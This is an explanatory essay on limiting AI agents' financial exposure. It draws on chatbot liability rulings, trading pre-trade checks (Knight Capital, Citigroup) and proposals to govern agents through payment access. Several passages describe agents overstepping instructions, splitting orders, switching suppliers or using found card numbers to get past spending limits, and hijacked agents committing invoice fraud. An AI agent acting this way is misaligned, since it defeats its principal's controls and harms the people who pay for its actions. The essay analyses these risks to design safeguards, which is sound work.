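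Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) explains that the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. The airline had carelessly given false information, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. The tribunal did not decide that the chatbot had made a contract or had apparent authority. Lawyers sometimes overstate the decision. For example, McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) says the tribunal enforced the chatbot's promise.

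Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot and apparently did not rely on any website terms that disclaimed liability. Sookman later added that the chatbot reportedly did not use AI.

An older case that Sookman cites bears more directly on unwanted contracts. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had made. The computer followed fixed instructions, and the court reasoned that its mistakes came from the people who had programmed it. That reasoning is harder to apply to a language model that disobeys a clear instruction.

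Later rulings have extended companies' responsibility for what their AI systems publish. On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false claims about two publishers in its AI-generated search summaries, which the court treated as Google's own statements (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). The case was about false claims, so it does not settle when an AI system can commit its user to a purchase. In October 2026, *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) still took *Moffatt* as its starting point.

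Some disputes over chatbots' offers never reach a court. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* reports that a home-warranty company agreed to honour its chatbot's offer after a customer went to a television station. No published ruling appears to deal with a buying agent that signed a contract against its principal's instructions, so a principal would be unwise to count on winning such a case.

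### An exposure ledger

Suppose an agent has a card with a total limit of $5,000. It signs up for a 12-month printing service at $2,000 a month and pays the first month by card. The contract includes a $3,000 charge if the printer is damaged. The agent then puts a $2,000 deposit on a trading platform, also by card, and opens a $10,000 position. It spends the last $1,000 on an online order. It then starts eight GPUs on a cloud account that bills monthly and leaves them running for ten days at about $35 an hour. Meanwhile, the trading position loses 30% before the platform can close it.

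| Part of the exposure | Where it comes from | Amount | Counted by the card limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash paid | First month of printing and the trading deposit | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Approved, not yet settled | The online order, which may settle 15% higher | $1,150 | $1,000 |
| Promised payments | Eleven months of printing ($22,000) and ten days of computing ($8,400) | $30,400 | $0 |
| Contingent liabilities | Possible damage to the printer | $3,000 | $0 |
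| Losses on borrowed positions | The trading loss beyond the deposit | $1,000 | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$39,550** | **$5,000** |

The issuer has applied the card's limit correctly, but the principal's exposure is nearly eight times that limit. Cancelling the card now would not reduce the other $34,550. The computing bill grows by $840 a day until someone turns off the machines, so the principal should do that first.

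This assumes that the printing contract binds the principal and that the trading platform can collect the extra $1,000. If neither is true, the total falls to $13,550, most of it for computing that the agent has already used.

### Controls on commitments

Five controls limit parts of this total that a payment cap does not reach.

| Control | What it would have done here | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
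| Prepaid funds | Stopped the computing when the balance ran out | Debts to sellers who can still send a bill |
| No authority to sign | Sent the printing contract to a person | Contracts made by email or by clicking "I agree" |
| Hard usage quotas | Limited the number of GPUs or their running time | Other providers, and anything that is not metered |
| Counting commitments against the budget | Refused the printing contract and the trading position | Promises that nobody reports to the ledger |
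| Notice to sellers | Weakened the printing company's claim that the agent had authority | Sellers who never received the notice |

Prepayment limits what the principal owes a particular seller only if the seller stops service when the balance reaches zero and cannot demand further payment. Even then, a small overrun is possible. OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* notes that requests already in progress may leave a slightly negative balance.

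Quotas can take effect before the cost arises. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends blocking expensive types of machine and setting alerts for when an agent starts a large one. AWS logs a new machine within minutes, but its cost can take a day to appear in the billing data. At the DN42 agent's average rate, a ten-minute delay would cost about $45, compared with more than $6,500 for a day. The quota also has to limit the number of machines, because an agent restricted to small ones could start hundreds of them. Schmidt is therefore too optimistic in writing that such an agent "caps its own damage".

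A ledger that reserves money before each payment could also count commitments against the budget. When the agent tried to sign the printing contract, the ledger would need to reserve the full $24,000 plus $3,000 for possible damage, so it would reject the contract under a $5,000 budget. For computing, it would reserve the hourly price times a maximum running time, and software outside the agent's control would shut the machines down at that limit. A day of the eight GPUs would require $840. For the trading position, the ledger would reserve the whole $10,000, since the price could fall to zero, and it would reject any trade without a maximum loss.

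A principal with a steady income may well be able to afford $2,000 a month, and an annual contract is often cheaper than twelve monthly ones. A separate, higher limit for long commitments may therefore make sense.

The ledger cannot block a promise that the agent makes by email. Notifying sellers of the agent's limits helps, because a seller who knows that the agent may not agree to anything longer than a month cannot reasonably believe that it may sign an annual contract. The principal's mail software could add this notice to every message, so that the agent could not leave it out. Signed mandates could give the same notice at checkout, although none of AP2's ten conditions limits the length of a contract. The principal then has to act consistently with the notice. If the principal paid for a seller's earlier annual contracts without complaint, that seller could argue that the limit was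 not real.

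## Pre-trade risk checks and the Knight Capital loss as a template

Long before anyone gave an AI agent a payment card, stockbrokers used software that could commit them to billions of dollars within minutes. Regulators require brokers to run pre-trade checks, which are automatic tests that an order must pass before it reaches a market. An exposure ledger for an agent would have to do much the same job. Brokers' failures are also unusually well documented, because regulators investigate them and publish their findings.

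### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas was a New Jersey brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a software error cost it more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated and issued *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). This is a settlement order, so Knight neither admitted nor denied most of what it describes.

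The error was in Knight's order router, a program that received "parent" orders from the firm's other systems, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. It had been waiting to happen for years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a feature of the router called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the function that counted how many shares of a parent order had already traded. Power Peg needed that count in order to stop. Nobody retested it.
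3. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. On the morning of 1 August, orders with that flag arrived. Seven servers processed them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders however many shares had already traded.

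Knight could have caught the mistake before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, one of its systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them.

Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. The router stayed connected to the market while technicians looked for the fault. During the search, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

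The unwanted trades collected in an internal Knight account with a $2 million position limit, but no software stopped the router when the account passed that limit. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but they had to know the limits already because the monitoring screen did not display them, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the unwanted ones came from.

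If the unwanted positions had grown steadily to their final size of $6.65 billion, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic stop at $50 million would have triggered within about 20 seconds. A person watching a screen could not have enforced either limit in time.

### A rule that was already in force

Regulators already required pre-trade checks when Knight made this loss. The SEC proposed Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in January 2010 and adopted it that November. Brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011 and with the rest from the end of November 2011. When the SEC (2013) announced Knight's $12 million penalty, it described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

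The SEC was particularly worried about brokers that let customers, such as hedge funds, send orders directly to an exchange under the broker's identifier. Some of these brokers did not check the orders first, although they were legally responsible for every trade. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted the rule, gives an example that looks prescient now. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

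The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to set credit or capital thresholds in advance, for each customer and for the firm as a whole, and to reject orders that would exceed them. The SEC requires brokers to count orders as they enter them, because exposure can build up quickly, but lets them apply a discount to orders that probably won't trade. Some firms had wanted to count only completed trades. A broker may also divide a customer's $1 million limit into fixed limits of $200,000 on each of five exchanges, but it then can't move unused room from one exchange to another. Splitting a budget among several agents has the same drawback.

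Brokers must also reject orders whose price, size or similarity to earlier orders suggests a mistake. The SEC's example of a typing error is an order for 2,000 shares at $2 entered as 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a spending cap would allow both or block both, but a comparison with the market price would catch the error. Duplicate orders are harder to judge because, as firms warned the SEC, a customer may have good reasons to send the same order twice. The SEC told firms to take each customer's usual trading into account.

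The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" over the financial checks. A customer's assurance that it has its own checks is not enough. A broker may let a customer that is also a registered broker run some of the regulatory compliance checks, but the first broker remains responsible for them.

Finally, the broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Certification makes the chief executive answerable for the controls, but it is poor evidence that they work. Knight had reviewed its controls before the loss and concluded that it complied. According to the SEC, Knight's initial reviewıdentified the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise.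 It fixed that system without considering whether others could send mistaken orders. Because of a drafting error that nobody noticed, the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

It is hard to tell how many disasters the rule has prevented, because blocked orders rarely make the news. Compliance is still uneven. *Market Access Rule*, from the brokerage industry's own regulator, FINRA, describes firms that set unreasonable thresholds and firms that let an exchange set their limits.

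### Kill functions and throttles

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) also requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, as an emergency measure, on every market they use. A firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Without that information, the firm might have to stop all its trading to stop one faulty program.

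A kill function cannot undo completed trades. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have held about $1.5 billion of unwanted positions, assuming steady growth. The regulation therefore also requires a throttle. Once an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the trading system must shut down automatically until a designated employee turns it back on. An alert alone would have been too slow, because alerts must reach staff within five seconds, and in five seconds Knight would have added another $12 million of positions at its average rate.

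Firms can send an order that their checks have blocked only as a temporary exception for a specific trade, after the risk management department has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, distinguishes a hard block, which a trader cannot override, from a soft block, which warns the trader. Under the briefing, traders should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting an order into smaller ones. Firms should also check the running total of child orders against the parent order, a check that Knight's eighth server had lost, in case the software gets stuck in a loop.

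### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

A trading error at Citigroup's London business shows that a firm can have most of these controls and still make a very large mistake. On 2 May 2022, a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of their value. Each unit was worth thousands of dollars, so the system created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks.

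| Stage | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | $7 billion |
| Sent to be sold over the rest of the day | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The trader did check the size of the basket, but a data feed was down, and the field showing the size used a price of −1 instead of the real price. It therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that could be overridden. A final confirmation box showed the remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

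The hard blocks applied to each stock separately and stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The other 291 orders were each below these limits but added up to $196 billion. London had only a soft warning for the total value of a basket, and because of the missing data, the warning showed the total as unavailable. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total since 2013, and its $4 billion limit would have stopped the whole basket.

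Monitoring by other staff did not help. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and its replacements did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's supervisor of banks and large investment firms, reports that another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the orders.

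Citigroup sold only 0.3% of the basket, but that was 24 times what the trader had intended to sell. An index of European shares fell by about 4% within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. Citigroup was also fortunate that the algorithm chosen was spreading the sales over the day. Another $24.6 billion of orders could still have been executed when the trader cancelled them, about 14 minutes after placing them.

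The two regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total. The PRA's share was its first penalty under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised it. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. Within two weeks, Citigroup had added a hard block in London on the total value of a basket and cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

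### The same rules for an agent's payments

Most of these requirements have a fairly direct equivalent for an AI agent that buys things.

| Requirement in trading | Rule for an agent's payments |
| --- | --- |
| Preset thresholds for each customer and the whole firm | Limit the exposure from each agent and from all agents together, and refuse anything above it automatically |
| Reject orders by price | Compare the unit price with a recent quote or the last price paid, and refuse if no comparison is available |
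| Reject orders by size | Limit the quantity and the total for the whole task, as well as each payment |
| Reject repeated orders | Compare everything ordered for a task with what the task called for |
| The broker alone controls the checks | Let only the principal or the payment provider change the limits, never the agent |
| Throttle | After a set number of payments, block the agent's credentials until a named person restores them |
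| Kill function | Revoke all credentials and cancel all pending payments with one command, and record which agent and task each payment belongs to |
| Review and certification | Test the whole chain after any change of model, tools or instructions, and have a named person approve it |

The rule about missing prices comes from Citigroup's mistake, in which a failed data feed disabled two of the trader's warnings and the order still went ahead. AP2's rule for unrecognised conditions is similarly cautious.

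Suppose a company asks its agent to buy 40 toner cartridges, four for each of ten offices. A cartridge usually costs $75, so the agent should place ten orders of $300, or $3,000 in total. But the suppliers' confirmations go to a spam folder. The agent concludes that the orders failed and places all ten again every minute for 45 minutes. The table shows how much it would spend with each control on its own, counting every payment from the moment the agent requests it.

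| Only control | Orders paid | Total spent | Unwanted spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 limit per payment | 450 | $135,000 | $132,000 |
| $20,000 monthly cap | 66 | $19,800 | $16,800 |
| Throttle after 15 payments | 15 | $4,500 | $1,500 |
| $3,300 budget for this task | 11 | $3,300 | $300 |
| Count of cartridges, up to 40 | 10 | $3,000 | $0 |

Like Citigroup's limit on each stock, the per-payment limit fails because every order is acceptable by itself. Counting cartridges works best because it compares the orders with the task, but the payment software needs the quantity in each order, which a card issuer normally doesn't have. The task budget needs only the payment amounts, but somebody has to set a new budget for each task. A throttle is cruder but needs no information about the task.

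A price check would catch a different mistake. If a supplier charges $112 a cartridge, an order for four costs $448 and stays under the $500 limit. A rule that refuses any price more than 20% above the usual $75 would block the order, because the most it allows is $90 a cartridge.

These checks would also sometimes hold up legitimate purchases. If an office needs four more cartridges, the count limit will block the order until a person raises the limit, and the throttle would interrupt any task that needs 16 payments. The company could raise the throttle to 50, but the same error would then cost $12,000 in unwanted toner before anything stopped it.

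When the throttle trips, the company should find out what went wrong before restoring the agent's card. Knight's technicians made changes while the router was still trading, and one change spread the fault to seven more servers. An employee who rewrites the toner agent's instructions while it can still pay could also make things worse, for example by telling it to try other suppliers.

### Where purchases differ from trades

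The rules about when a check happens and who controls it carry over well to agent spending, because they need only amounts, counts and times, which any payment system has. The underlying fault can also be the same. Knight's server and the toner agent both repeat an action because the part that decides whether to continue doesn't receive confirmation that the action has already succeeded.

Price checks carry over much less well. All ordinary shares in a company are identical, and an exchange publishes their price throughout the day. Toner is similar, since many shops sell the same cartridge, but a translation or a day of a lawyer's time has no comparable standard price. Fees on RentAHuman vary so much that a price limit there would either refuse ordinary jobs or allow almost anything. Price checks can fail in markets too. Knight's router had one, but it did not apply to the 212 orders because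 they had arrived before the market opened. Citigroup had loosened one of its price checks from 5% to 15% during the pandemic and had not reviewed it in the two years since.

A trading firm can also reverse a mistaken position by selling the shares it didn't want or buying back those it shouldn't have sold, so it loses only the difference in price. Knight's loss was about 7% of its unwanted positions, and Citigroup's was about 3% of what it sold. The company with 1,760 surplus toner cartridges would probably recover much less, and nobody can resell an errand that a worker has already run. A broker can therefore set its position limits well above the loss it is willing to bear, but a principal has to assume that an agent could lose everything it is allowed to spend.

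Shopping is slower than trading, so an employee has more time to stop a faulty agent. At ten orders a minute, the toner agent would spend at most about $15,000 if an employee responded to an alert within five minutes. Five minutes at Knight's pace would have produced more than $700 million of positions. This advantage disappears if the agent buys database lookups or model calls, which can take a fraction of a second each.

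Firms also have plenty of data for setting their limits. ESMA expects them to use quantitative data and to record how often each check blocks an order. A busy broker would learn a lot from a week of these records, but the owner of a household agent that makes ten purchases a month would need years to learn whether a 20% price limit is too strict, and would probably have changed the model several times by then. Agent providers could pool data from many customers, but the pooled data would describe a typical household, which may differ from the owner's.

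Another difference is that Knight's router could not look for a way around a limit. An AI agent trying to finish its task might split an order, choose another supplier or use a card number it found in an email. In this respect it resembles a trader more than a router. Trading rules already address traders who try to evade limits, and the rule against splitting orders would apply to agents with little change. However, a broker can put checks on every connection it has to an exchange, while a principal may not know all the ways its agent could pay.

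ESMA notes that some firms use machine learning, including generative AI, to produce the signals their trading algorithms act on, often with no human in between. It says firms should consider the resulting risks when designing their checks. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. This problem is harder for a company whose agent runs on a hosted model, because the provider may update the model even when the company changes nothing.

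The most important difference is how visible the harm is. A mistaken trade affects other people mainly through prices, which everyone can see. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume. Some investors got worse prices and others got better ones, and the SEC could measure the effect afterwards. In the fake-invoice fraud, the hijacked agent buys a domain name and an email service once, at the normal price. These purchases pass every check on price, size, repetition and total exposure, because none of those figures reflects the loss to the customer who later pays the invoice.

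The closest equivalent in the Market Access Rule is a separate requirement to block trades in securities that a customer may not trade. For an agent, this kind of scope restriction works only as well as the list of permitted sellers. Regulators also don't expect pre-trade checks to catch deliberate market abuse. The SEC accepts that brokers look for fraud and manipulation after the trade, and the European Commission requires automated surveillance that produces alerts by the end of the next trading day. This surveillance depends on a complete record of orders in a standard form. In the agent's case, the domain registrar, the email company, the card issuer and the victim's bank would each have a record of one ordinary transaction, with nothing to connect them.

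## Payment access as a way to govern agents

In the fake-invoice fraud, the hijacked agent's principal sees only a $20 charge on a card statement. A regulator that could combine payment records from several firms would see more, and could set limits for agents whose principals set none. Denton proposes using the payment system this way.

### Denton's case

Denton starts with computing power, which governments can already use to control AI development. Advanced chips are easy to count and detect, few firms make them, and those firms can refuse to sell. But chip controls do little about a finished model connected to new tools. Denton argues that payments have the same useful properties at this later stage, because most money passes through a few banks, card networks and payment firms that can see and block transactions.

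The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call these two abilities the "panopticon" and "chokepoint" effects. Governments already rely on both to enforce sanctions and money-laundering rules. Denton writes that enforcement doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it makes unwanted behaviour difficult enough.

Denton lists five possible regulations. The table applies each to the fake-invoice fraud.

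| Proposal | What it would involve | Effect on the $20 purchase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registering wallets that agents control | A record of who is responsible for each wallet | Doesn't stop it, but helps investigators trace it |
| Tighter management of software connections | Payment firms decide which programs may connect and what they may do | Stops an unknown agent, but not an approved one that someone has hijacked |
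| Purpose restrictions, or caps on value or volume | Legal limits on what agents buy or how much they spend | A cap has no effect, but a ban on buying domain names would stop it |
| Flagging unusual activity | Software refers suspicious payments to a person | Probably none, since the purchase looks ordinary |
| Powers to cut agents off in high-risk situations | An authority can suspend agents' payments at short notice | Prevents later purchases, once someone has noticed the fraud |

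Together, the rules would create a two-tier financial system in which people keep their present freedom and agents have less. Denton calls this "reversible unhobbling", because a government could relax the rules if fears about agents turned out to be exaggerated. A central bank might hold the emergency powers, a consumer regulator might run the register, and industry standards might cover software connections. Denton also suggests a new authority could do all of this.

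A principal could get around a legal cap on each wallet by opening more wallets, just as a company could get around separate caps on its agents by adding more agents. To prevent this, the register would have to link every wallet to its principal and keep a shared count across competing payment firms, which would require much more detailed records than registration alone.

Withdrawing payment access, which Denton calls a "kill switch", is also an imperfect way to stop an agent. An agent can keep using a server it has already paid for, and a cloud account that bills monthly may let the agent run up new charges for weeks.

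Denton's list draws on *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Alan Chan and co-authors. They define agent infrastructure as shared systems and protocols outside the agent that influence how it interacts with the world. The infrastructure's three functions are to link actions to particular agents or people, to shape interactions, and to detect and remedy harm. For example, one system might tie an agent to a verified user, and another might reverse the agent's actions after a mistake.

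Card payment systems already perform a version of each function. Issuers identify their customers, apply spending limits, look for fraud and reverse some charges. Much of the appeal of Denton's idea is that regulators could extend these systems to agents instead of building new ones. But payment systems have no record of an agent sending a free email or publishing a false story, so they could be only one part of the infrastructure that Chan and co-authors describe.

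### What the IMF and regulators have said

In their International Monetary Fund note, Davidovic and Tourpe discuss similar controls but do not recommend a particular policy. They say regulators need to consider "Know Your Agent" rules, which would give every financial bot a verifiable identity linked to a legal entity. They also discuss human approval for large or risky payments, and supervised testing before wide release.

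The note also argues for controls above the level of a single principal. Many agents may run on similar models and respond to the same information in the same way. Suppose 100,000 customers of one bank each tell an agent to keep $10,000 of savings wherever the interest rate is highest. A rival raises its rate, and $1 billion leaves the bank in an afternoon. Each customer wanted the transfer, and no household's spending cap would prevent the outflow. Only the bank, the payment system or a regulator could see the total.

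However, emergency controls also carry risks. According to Davidovic and Tourpe, a badly designed kill switch could become a single point of failure or give attackers a way to shut down legitimate payments. They prefer several switches under separate control, with graduated responses. For example, a regulator worried about a faulty model might first stop agents that use it from paying anyone new, while letting rent and electricity payments continue. Requiring human approval can also do harm, since a delayed payment may leave the recipient without enough money to make its own payments.

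Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has since gone further than the IMF note did on human approval. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports a speech in which she said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human was unlikely to be able to oversee every action. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (Bank Underground, May 2026) also predicts that identity checks will move from customers to agents. Like Denton's post on the same blog, it does not state the Bank's policy.

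Other British authorities have mostly begun reviews or pointed to existing law. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists a Financial Conduct Authority review of AI in retail finance, a Treasury plan that includes work on agent payments, and a March paper from the competition regulator confirming that consumer law applies to AI agents. None of these creates the register or emergency powers that Denton describes.

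### JPMorgan acts alone

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, set its own limits on outside agents without waiting for a common rule. On 13 October 2026 its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said it would not let just any outside agent into customers' accounts because of the risk to customers and the bank. According to Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, the bank blocks agents it detects using customers' login details, but still lets customers share their data through approved services.

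A month later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that JPMorgan was also blocking agents from shopping with card numbers customers had given them. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) summarises that report. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Stripe was getting agents' purchases through with one-time virtual cards, but merchants said these counted as commercial cards and cost more to accept.

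A customer with a Chase card and a Citigroup card could therefore give the agent the Citigroup number. The block may have protected JPMorgan from some disputes, but it probably did little to limit what that customer's agent could buy. The Stripe route, like the nominee who places orders for a fee, replaces a refusal with a higher cost, although here the merchant pays it.

Even if most banks blocked agents, many households could still have a card that an agent can use. Suppose a household has three cards from three issuers, and each issuer blocks agents with probability *q*, independently of the others. The agent has no usable card with probability *q*³. If *q* is 60%, agents have no usable card in about 22% of such households. If *q* is 90%, about 27% of the households still have at least one card that works.

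A bank that refuses purchases by agents may also lose that business to a competitor. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* quotes a consultant who warns that customers may start opening their AI agent instead of their bank's app. A rule that applied to every card issuer would remove this disadvantage. Visa and Mastercard could impose one through their networks, which are far more concentrated than card issuers, but both companies want agents to use their cards.

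So far, they have worked together on how to recognise agents. Forkast reports that on 10 September, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International announced a shared framework for tracing an agent's operator, certifying agents and monitoring transactions. This could become the common register that Denton wants, though private companies would write its rules.

JPMorgan may not want to exclude agents for long, either. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026) relayed a report that the bank was talking with leading technology companies about integrating its cards with their agents. The block and the talks are consistent if the bank mainly objects to agents holding customers' credentials without its agreement. The block would then be a way to set terms, and would be weak evidence on whether banks could keep agents out permanently.

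### Agents that look like their principals

A two-tier system has to identify which payments come from agents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that banks struggle to do this. Unnamed sources said that major American banks had found outside agents in customers' accounts, usually with the customer's login and permission, and that some agents seemed to exceed their instructions. One executive said it was hard to distinguish an agent authorised by the customer from one that had broken in.

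These accounts need some caution. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley told Mills it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, and that Reuters could not immediately verify the reported detections. The difficulty is plausible, however, because fraud software flags departures from human habits. It may flag an agent's purchase at three in the morning as theft, yet fail to distinguish an agent that imitates its principal from the principal.

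Even a good detector of agents' payments would inconvenience many people. Suppose agents make 1% of a bank's million daily card payments. A detector that catches 90% of agents' payments and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else's will stop 9,000 payments by agents and 9,900 by people. The bank could ask customers to confirm flagged payments instead of refusing them, but an agent with access to the customer's phone or email might be able to confirm them too.

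A better approach is to give honest agents a reason to identify themselves. American Express already promises to cover mistaken purchases, but only those made by registered agents. Meta and the customer service company Sierra are developing Poppy, a protocol that would let a personal agent identify itself to a business and show that it has the customer's permission. For companies, GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a worldwide identification code for legal entities, proposes credentials that prove which organisation an agent works for and what it may do. Most households have no such code, and GLEIF would benefit if its code became the standard.

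These incentives work for a principal who wants smooth payments and refunds, but a fraudster would leave the agent unregistered and have it pay as a person. Hong describes a Cloud Security Alliance report on a campaign in which three AI agents allegedly helped to breach at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. An agent with a stolen card number appears under the victim's name, so a register of agents would not list it, and the ordinary defences against card theft would have to stop it.

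### Payments outside the banks

An agent could also avoid banks by using crypto. Denton replies that most buying and hiring still depends on regulated finance, that regulators can watch the points where tokens are exchanged for ordinary money, and that even decentralised networks tend to develop hubs, such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers.

Consumers have good reasons to stay with cards. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI’s money bots are here and everyone wants to handle their cash* (2026) points to refunds and dispute procedures that stablecoins cannot yet match. In March, Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist* (2026) described companies building for a market that hardly existed.

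These facts are less reassuring when someone has hijacked an agent or built it for crime. A thief has no use for a refund procedure and may prefer payments that nobody can reverse. Denton's reply is also weakest for computing power and data, which sellers can deliver online for tokens without a bank. These goods include what an agent would need to copy itself.

Strict rules for cards could make this problem worse. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that new payment systems for agents may offer customers less protection. If a register made cards slow or intrusive to use, some honest principals would move to those systems, and regulators would have less information about their agents too.

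### Lawful users and private gatekeepers

A register of agents' payments would also reveal private details about their principals. If an agent buys a household's medicines, train tickets and books, anyone with access to the register could learn about the household's health, movements and reading. Banks already hold much of this information, but a shared count across payment firms would combine it. A less intrusive register could hold only the name of the responsible person, with payment details released after a court order. It would still help to trace the fake-invoice fraud, but it couldn't be used to enforce a cap across several wallets.

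Excluding agents would affect some customers more than others. If a bank blocks agents, a sighted customer can type in the card number, but a blind customer who relies on an agent because a shop's website works badly with other software may lose access to that shop. Denton's two tiers separate people from agents less neatly than they appear to, because restricting an agent also restricts the person using it, even if that person has done nothing wrong.

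Private firms may have mixed motives for refusing agents. In September, Amazon barred Meta's shopping agent, Muse, from its site. PYMNTS's *Amazon Bars Meta’s Muse AI Agent From eCommerce Marketplace* (2026) gives security and privacy concerns as the reason. Yet Amazon's own assistant, Rufus, makes purchases on other companies' websites, according to Davidovic and Tourpe. The security concerns may be genuine, but Amazon also gains when customers use Rufus instead of a competitor's agent. Banks have a similar interest in keeping customers in their own apps.

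A public rule could reduce this problem by stating what an agent must prove, requiring firms to accept any agent that proves it, and providing a right of appeal. But mistakes would do more harm, because someone wrongly excluded from a national register may have nowhere else to go, while someone JPMorgan wrongly refuses can use another bank. The best arrangement is probably to set a common standard for identifying agents, leave most decisions to refuse a payment to competing firms, and reserve emergency powers for a public authority.

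### Two readings of the same evidence

The events of 2026 give some support to the view, held by Narayanan and Kapoor, that institutions will adapt. Agents still make few payments, which gives regulators time. Banks noticed a new risk and restricted it, and within weeks JPMorgan was reportedly negotiating a safer form of access. Hong also describes the German broker Scalable Capital, which had already opened its platform to outside AI models in August, on terms that required users to approve trades and barred the models from withdrawing money. On this view, the confusion resembles the early years of online card payments, when fraud controls lagged sales and then improved.

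People who expect agents to outpace institutions, as the AI Futures Project does, would emphasise that agents were inside customers' accounts before banks could recognise them, and that the strictest bank's customers could use another card. An opinion article in American Banker makes the same comparison with early online shopping but treats it as a warning, because the industry is again building ways to accept payments faster than ways to verify who is paying. Governments have also been slow to use powers they already have. According to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained in April that Britain's regime for supervising technology companies critical to finance was "sitting unused".

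The disagreement is largely about whether the next few years will resemble the last thirty. Online card fraud grew only as fast as human criminals could manage, so banks had years to learn from it. If agents improve much faster than that, a register that takes three years to build may describe agents that nobody uses any more. But better AI also helps banks detect fraud, and a bank can refuse a payment even if the agent requesting it is more capable than the bank's own systems, provided the bank can tell that the request came from an agent.

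Banks could test that last condition now. They could give successive models test cards, ask them to shop without being recognised as agents, and publish how many purchases got past the detector and how many human customers it stopped. If stronger models kept getting through more often, detection would be a poor basis for Denton's two tiers, and regulators would do better to focus on limits that apply whoever is paying.
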